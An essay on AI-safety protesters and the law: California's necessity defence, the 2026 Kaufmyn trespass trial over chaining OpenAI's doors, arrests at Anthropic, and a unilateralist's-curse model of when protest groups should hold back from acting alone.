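California's necessity defense requires that the defendant actually believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have believed it too. The first requirement resembles Parfit's belief-relative test, and the second is close to his evidence-relative one. The defense fails for a protester whose sincere belief is absurd. It also fails for one who blocks a door for some other reason, even if a reasonable person would have thought it necessary. A further requirement is that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency, which could be a problem for a former AI engineer who spent years building the systems she now wants to stop.

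Both belief requirements are about the act. A juror could agree that AI will probably kill everyone and still think it unreasonable to believe that chaining a door was necessary to prevent it. But the instruction doesn't set a minimum probability of harm. If a child locked in a hot car had a 10% chance of dying, most people would think it reasonable to break the window. So an AI protester wouldn't have to persuade a jury that extinction was more likely than not. She would have trouble showing that the blockade protected humanity in the way that breaking the window protects the child.

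Jurors may never get to consider any of this. A judge must give the instruction if the defendant asks for it and there is substantial evidence for the defence, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to accept the defence if it believed the evidence. The judge did not allow the defence in the recent trial of Zoe Rosenberg, an animal rights activist who had taken chickens from a slaughterhouse in Sonoma County (Dorf on Law, *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing*, 2025).

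California also refuses the defence to people who interfere with another person's constitutional rights. In *People v. Garziano*, a 1991 case about a protest at an abortion clinic, the court held that those who break the law in this way "because of firmly held beliefs must be prepared to suffer the consequences". The exclusion may not apply to AI protests, since training a model is not obviously a constitutional right. But the case shows the risk of relying on sincerity, because many opponents of abortion are as firmly convinced that they are saving lives as any AI protester is.

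A more recent decision makes the necessity defence harder for anyone who plans a protest. The lawyer John Simpson (2026) summarises the case, *People v. Hsiung* (30 April 2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of Direct Action Everywhere, had joined incursions onto a chicken farm and a duck farm. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained teams beforehand. The court thought this preparation undermined the claim that they had faced an emergency and had no choice. It also found no evidence that Hsiung had used a state procedure for reporting animal cruelty.

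This reasoning is uncomfortable for a conscientious protester. She should plan carefully, because planning lets her keep people safe and seek advice from those who disagree with her. But more planning makes her act look less like a response to an emergency.

The same decision gives sincere belief a limited role in offences that require the prosecution to prove a specific intent, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The court ruled that Hsiung should have been able to argue that he honestly, though wrongly, thought the law of necessity permitted his trespass. It reversed his convictions for that offence and for conspiracy, but upheld his conviction for refusing to leave private property. According to the Daily Journal, the state attorney general's office objected that the ruling makes a defendant's "own moral code" a defence to such crimes. The objection seems overstated,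 since the mistake has to be about the law, and being certain that AI will kill us isn't a mistake about the law of trespass.

### The Kaufmyn trial

Wynd Kaufmyn taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years and became one of Stop AI's lead organisers. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, she and other members protested at OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) describes what happened, based on the evidence at trial. The protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

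KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Stop AI was demanding that OpenAI shut down and that the government permanently ban AGI.

If the protesters had accepted the offer of the sidewalk, they could still have said everything they wanted to say to anyone who came to the door. They refused to give up the obstruction and the arrest that came with it. They could reply that the arrest was itself a way of being heard, and events have partly supported them. Hardly anyone had come to hear Kaufmyn before the trial, but newspapers and broadcasters in several countries reported her jailing.

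Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. Kaufmyn said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. Mishaan had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evidence that might support that argument, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. When the case came up for trial in 2026, Gazetteer SF reported that the defence team hoped to issue it again. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and less if he didn't.

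Her stated reasons didn't depend on near-certainty. Before the trial she cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". Later, speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026), she said that AI systems "may kill all of us", which someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could also believe. She also blamed the technology for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides.

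Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her as an expert witness. It is unclear from the prosecutor's statement and the press accounts of the trial what probability of extinction, if any, he gave the jury. Knowing this would help in judging how reasonable her belief looked to the jurors. If he said 10%, for example, they could have relied on his estimate without accepting Stop AI's.

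Russell also testified that spring in a separate OpenAI case, Elon Musk's civil lawsuit against the company. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge barred him from discussing extinction. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he spoke about dangers such as discrimination, misinformation and a winner-take-all race. The trial was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the size of the extinction risk was irrelevant, though it would have been central to a necessity defence.

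On 9 June 2026 the district attorney announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Mishaan later said the judge, Michael Begert, had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues". She presumably meant the charge of interfering with a business, not the trespass charge. The dismissal would leave three convictions.

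The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, reduced to seven by credit for time in custody. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

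The community service and a short stay-away order could count as penalties on Lefkowitz's view. The jail term is harder to classify, since even a week in jail usually expresses condemnation. The district attorney also welcomed the verdict as a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger the public. Still, Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days.

The judge in the English climate case told the activists, who had compared themselves with civil rights protesters, that pleading guilty would have supported the comparison, because those protesters accepted the consequences of breaking the law. Kaufmyn went to trial, but she had said beforehand that she would accept the consequences, and she turned herself in. Pleading necessity is compatible with accepting the consequences, since a defendant can admit what she did, ask the court to find it justified, and respect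 the court's decision if it rules against her.

### What the jury may have decided

It isn't clear whether the judge instructed the jury on necessity. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that the jury rejected the protester's necessity defence. The Israeli site ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) says that the jurors weren't convinced that the fear justified breaking the law. These accounts suggest that the jury considered the defence, but Krueger is a supporter, neither report describes an instruction, and the district attorney's statement doesn't mention necessity.

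Russell's testimony doesn't settle the matter. In a 2016 climate trial in Washington State, the judge let five activists present a necessity defense and then told the jury not to consider it, according to Common Dreams (2016). The jurors convicted them of trespass and acquitted them of obstructing a train. One juror reportedly thanked them for "the education". Jurors can evidently learn from protesters, and perhaps agree with them about the danger, but still convict them.

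We can't infer from the verdict whether Kaufmyn's belief was reasonable. The jury may never have received the instruction. If it did, we can conclude only that she failed to prove at least one of six things, because jurors don't have to give their reasons. They may have thought that her fear of AI was reasonable but that there was no emergency. Nobody had shown in February 2025 that extinction was days or weeks away. They may also have thought that she had legal alternatives, including one a few feet from where she sat.

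A protester might reply that the emergency is the last chance to act, which can come long before the harm. If a bridge will collapse next month and the only crew that can repair it leaves tonight, the emergency is tonight. This is a sensible way to think about AI, since a dangerous system might be impossible to stop once somebody has built it. But Kaufmyn would have needed evidence that early 2025 was such a moment, and that blocking a door on a Saturday would make a difference.

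She has since turned to one of the alternatives. After her sentencing, she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI had begun demonstrating at City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could use that remark against the next defendant, but it doesn't prove that the alternative was adequate. San Francisco's supervisors have little power over a technology that companies are developing around the world.

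An acquittal would have been just as hard to interpret. Jurors might have liked a retired teacher and thought two weeks in jail was too much for chaining a door. Neither verdict would settle the moral question. Lefkowitz's right would matter most to a protester whose necessity defence had failed, since it doesn't require her to have been correct about the danger.

### The arrests at Anthropic

After Kaufmyn's release, Stop AI blocked another door, at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. It did so on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. More than 100 people had protested outside earlier that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their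 own successors. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that police arrested four of the Stop AI members who blocked the entrance, then cited them. News reports of the protest don't mention any formal charges.

If prosecutors charge them, the four could make a better case than Kaufmyn that their fear was reasonable. A court would judge their belief by what people knew in November 2026, and by then Anthropic had admitted in its prospectus that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their next generations without supervision. The four would have more trouble with the other requirements. Many people had protested lawfully outside the same building that day, and reporters had listened to them. *Hsiung* would also make it harder for the four to claim an emergency if they had planned the blockade around the share listing, or to say in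 good faith that they thought necessity would cover it.

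## When many people could each decide to act alone

When a few members of Stop AI blocked Anthropic's entrance, the people who had protested lawfully outside that day had no say in the decision. But anyone who read about the arrests could easily have blamed all the protesters.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on her own estimate of its value, the person who overestimates it most decides for all of them. In 1859, for example, a landowner called Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but Austin's shipment was enough to start a plague.

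Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

### Five groups and one door

Suppose five groups could each blockade an AI company, and all of them want only what is best for everyone. The blockade would do more harm than good, and its true value is −1. Each group estimates this value, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group acts if its estimate is above zero, which means overestimating the value by more than 1. This happens about 16% of the time.

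If p is that probability and N is the number of groups, then

P(at least one group acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one of five groups goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. With twenty groups it is about 97%. None of the groups is selfish, and each is as likely to guess too low as too high. The average of their estimates will usually be close to −1, but the highest estimate alone determines whether the blockade happens. If the blockade were worth +1 instead, at least one of the five groups would almost certainly go ahead, which is the right result. A movement of many independent groups will therefore often carry out a bad act, though it will seldom miss a good one.

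These figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. The next table shows how the chance of a harmful blockade changes if they aren't. Here, a correlation of 0.5 means that half the variation in the errors comes from something the groups share.

| Groups able to act | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
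| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

AI protesters' errors are surely correlated, because many of them have read the same books and heard the same stories about which past campaigns succeeded. This makes it less likely that one group will misjudge a blockade that the others judge correctly, but it also makes the groups' agreement less reassuring. Five groups with independent errors would approve the harmful blockade by majority vote only about 3% of the time. If the five always made the same errors, they would approve it 16% of the time, as often as a single group would.

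In this model, protesters make errors about whether a blockade does good, not about how likely extinction is. But a protester with a higher extinction estimate has a lower threshold for acting, so those with the highest estimates are the most likely to act on a mistaken belief that blockades help.

### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the excess of bad acts. They describe three ways to follow it.

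The most obvious remedy is to share information and reasons before anyone acts. If the five groups averaged their estimates and their errors were independent, they would go ahead with the harmful blockade only about 1% of the time. But people can tell each other everything they know and still disagree, as the sceptical and worried forecasters did after eight weeks of argument. The organisers of an illegal blockade may also be unwilling to tell four other groups about it.

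Another method works without any discussion. A protester can ask what she would believe if hers were the only group in favour, since that is when her decision makes the most difference. (If another group would blockade the company anyway, she can't prevent it by staying at home.) Suppose she starts out thinking that the blockade is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Learning only that her own estimate is favourable should make her 84% confident that it is worth +1, which is odds of about 5.3. If four other groups have each independently reached the opposite conclusion, each of them divides her odds by 5.3:

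new odds = 5.3 / 5.3^4 ≈ 0.007

Her confidence should fall from 84% to less than 1%, but it should fall less if the other groups rely on the same sources. If the four count as one independent opinion, it should fall only to 50%. She learns almost nothing from their inaction if they have never considered a blockade, or if they thought it was a good idea but were afraid of going to jail.

Someone who doesn't know what the others think can still reduce the risk of a harmful act by requiring a higher estimate before she acts. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the true values of possible acts also follow a bell curve, centred on zero. If only one person could act, she should do so when her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Four groups that followed this rule would carry out the harmful blockade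 about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still carry out a blockade worth +1 about 94% of the time.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the problem. But few people could do the calculation, partly because they seldom know how many others are considering the same act. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest a third way, in which each person leaves the decision to the group. Those who could act can hold a majority vote or, if that isn't possible, imagine how one would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the risk in the five-group example from 58% to 16%.

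The third method differs most from conciliation. Bostrom and colleagues summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". A protester who loses the vote can keep her estimate and go on telling the others they are wrong, as long as she doesn't act alone.

The steadfast view therefore doesn't justify a blockade. Suppose Kelly is right that a protester who has weighed the evidence correctly may stay at 90%. Even if she is also certain that a blockade would help, she has a reason to stay at home if four of the five groups vote against it, because a movement whose members all act on their own estimates will do harm more often than one whose members accept the result of a vote. This reason is weaker if she has good evidence that she judges protests better than the others do, since the model assumes that everyone's errors are equally large.

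### Who should have a vote

If only people able to blockade a company may vote, the result will probably favour blockades. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't act because they decided earlier that the act was a bad idea and never prepared for it. For example, campaigners who think blockades backfire don't buy chains or look for a defence lawyer. One could also give a vote to everyone the act would affect, including the company's employees.

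Stop AI has appealed to the opinion of a much larger group, the American public. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent the development of superintelligent AI, and complains that OpenAI and the government disregard the will of the people. But the poll was about regulation, and a person can want regulation while thinking that blockades make it less likely. The post also concedes that clicking on an answer takes little commitment and that most Americans probably don't feel strongly about the question yet.

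In other cases, a wider vote can favour acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them, but many people outside the government might have voted for it.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs if these would solve the problem. Applied strictly, this would rule out nearly all civil disobedience. But they accept that existing procedures can be biased, and a protester who thinks the political process has ignored a serious danger is accusing it of bias.

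### Which protests the model fits

The model fits best when a few people can carry out an act and the whole movement suffers if it goes badly, and violence is the clearest case. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but both it and Stop AI still had to answer questions about it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI meet the anti AI groups facing questions* (2026) that people easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology with groups that want to regulate or pause it.

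Other campaigns have the same difficulty. In November 2026 Dutch activists climbed a fence at a Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam and clashed with police, who said an officer was slightly hurt. Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam* reports that a coalition against data centres, including branches of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, had to explain that it had not instigated or promoted direct action there.

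A short, peaceful blockade fits this pattern less closely. Three or four people can carry one out, and other campaigners share any backlash, but it does much less damage than a firebomb. Bostrom and colleagues think the problem is milder when people can undo an act. Police can cut a protester's chain in minutes, but it may take years to win back a legislator who has started to think of AI campaigners as criminals.

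The model fits a march badly, because a march achieves nothing unless many people join, and that requirement works much like a vote. Suppose a march would be worth −1 and takes place only if at least ten of the twenty people who could join turn up. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more wrongly decide to go is about 0.04%, compared with a 97% chance that at least one of them would wrongly carry out an act she could do alone. PauseAI's British branch depends on collective acts, since its strategy, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, is to organise large numbers of citizens to call for a pause.

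Hunger strikes are harder to classify. One person can start a strike and bears most of the harm, but if the striker died, people would judge the movement by that death. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a cofounder of Stop AI, began a 30-day strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, soon began his own outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that the strikes got a lot of press coverage but no response from either company.

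During his strike, Trazzi told a sceptical commenter that he was pretty confident it would do more good than harm. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he later offered his own documentary as the best answer he could give, and mentioned support from employees inside DeepMind. That support is some evidence in his favour, but under the model there is a special reason to distrust a striker's verdict on his own strike, since he is likely to be the person who thought most highly of the idea from the start.

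### Companies that act alone

Protesters can reply that AI companies also act alone, and on a far larger scale. Reichstadter told Futurism that none of the companies has a right to endanger "all of our lives" (*Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*).

This is a fair criticism of the companies. If several of them could each build superintelligence, and each will do so once it thinks the risk is acceptable, the one that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. The companies also stand to make a lot of money, which probably makes them more likely to underestimate it. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports a common defence of letting AI systems improve themselves, which is that if one laboratory stops, another will carry on. If so, a single company can achieve little by holding back,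 but all of them would have a reason to want a common rule.

This doesn't mean that protesters may ignore each other's objections. They should hold back because a single group may be wrong about whether a blockade helps, and a company's recklessness doesn't improve the group's judgement. If the blockade backfires, the protesters will have made it easier for the company to carry on.

The companies' behaviour does affect who is entitled to object. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Four agree to hold a vote and accept the result. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the outcome. It seems unfair to let it influence the others when it won't be bound by the vote itself. Likewise, a company that gives nobody else a vote on building superintelligence has little standing to demand a vote on whether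 people protest outside its offices. But other campaigners can still object, since they may suffer the consequences if the protesters are wrong.

Protesters would have a stronger duty to hold back if one of them could stop a company alone, for example by destroying its data centres. The most pessimistic person would then decide for everyone, as the most optimistic company does now. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, as when a single permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Suppose a new AI system would be worth +1 to the world, and twenty people could each sabotage it. If their errors in judging its value were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them wrongly did so.

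### What the groups do

PauseAI leaves the least to individual judgement. Its *Protesters Code of Conduct* requires participants to pledge non-violence, and warns that violence is the quickest way to undermine the group's message. Its leaders don't allow illegal direct action either. PauseAI also tells members to be open to being wrong about how to prevent AI risks, and to be extra careful not to look crazy.

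That ban led to the founding of Stop AI. Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and both wanted to use civil resistance. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes PauseAI as saying that the two founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leadership would not let them take illegal direct action. The ban kept PauseAI out of the blockades but couldn't prevent them, because the people most in favour left and formed a group it didn't cover.

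Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation, so it rules out violence but not breaking the law. Transformer describes Stop AI's attitude to other AI safety groups as extremely adversarial, so it seems unlikely that Stop AI would ask them to vote on its blockades.

Pull The Plug, a British group, also favours direct action. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded it with Frieda Lurken, a cofounder of Extinction Rebellion. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, which would take the decision away from the most optimistic company. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian report, puts its membership at about 300. In autumn 2026 some members burst into a dinner at a London hotel where an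 Nvidia executive was due to speak. The disruption was small and brief, so the model gives little reason to object to it.

PauseAI and Pull The Plug organised the London march of February 2026 together, although they disagree about tactics. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the Guardian that direct action like that of climate protesters who glue themselves to roads is "extremely counterproductive". In a copy of the report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website, he predicts that it would let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminals. If he is right, such action by Pull The Plug would also harm PauseAI. Groups that march together could at least warn each other of such plans and listen to objections before acting.

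Most campaigners don't go nearly as far as Stop AI. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho 2026), a report for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. It was published on 2 December, the tenth day of Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic. Advocates who avoid drastic measures may still be sincere. Many of them may fear that such protests would backfire, and be holding back for much the same reasons as Bostrom and colleagues give.

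They may also be holding back too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would do harm in a group that is already too reluctant to act alone, and that much of what we now regard as progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a serious concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys, thinks some of the people around her are too cautious. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that getting the public involved is not very dangerous, though some of them seem to regard the public as powerful, unpredictable and risky to rouse. Her argument supports public campaigning better than it supports blockades, since people can tell the public about AI without a blockade.

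The law already discourages people from acting alone. Someone who risks two weeks in jail will usually wait until she is fairly sure that a blockade is worthwhile, much like the people in the model who wait for an estimate above 1. If the fear of jail deters enough people, the principle of conformity requires no further restraint. But that fear does little to deter protesters who see arrest as part of the protest, and they are the most likely to block a door.
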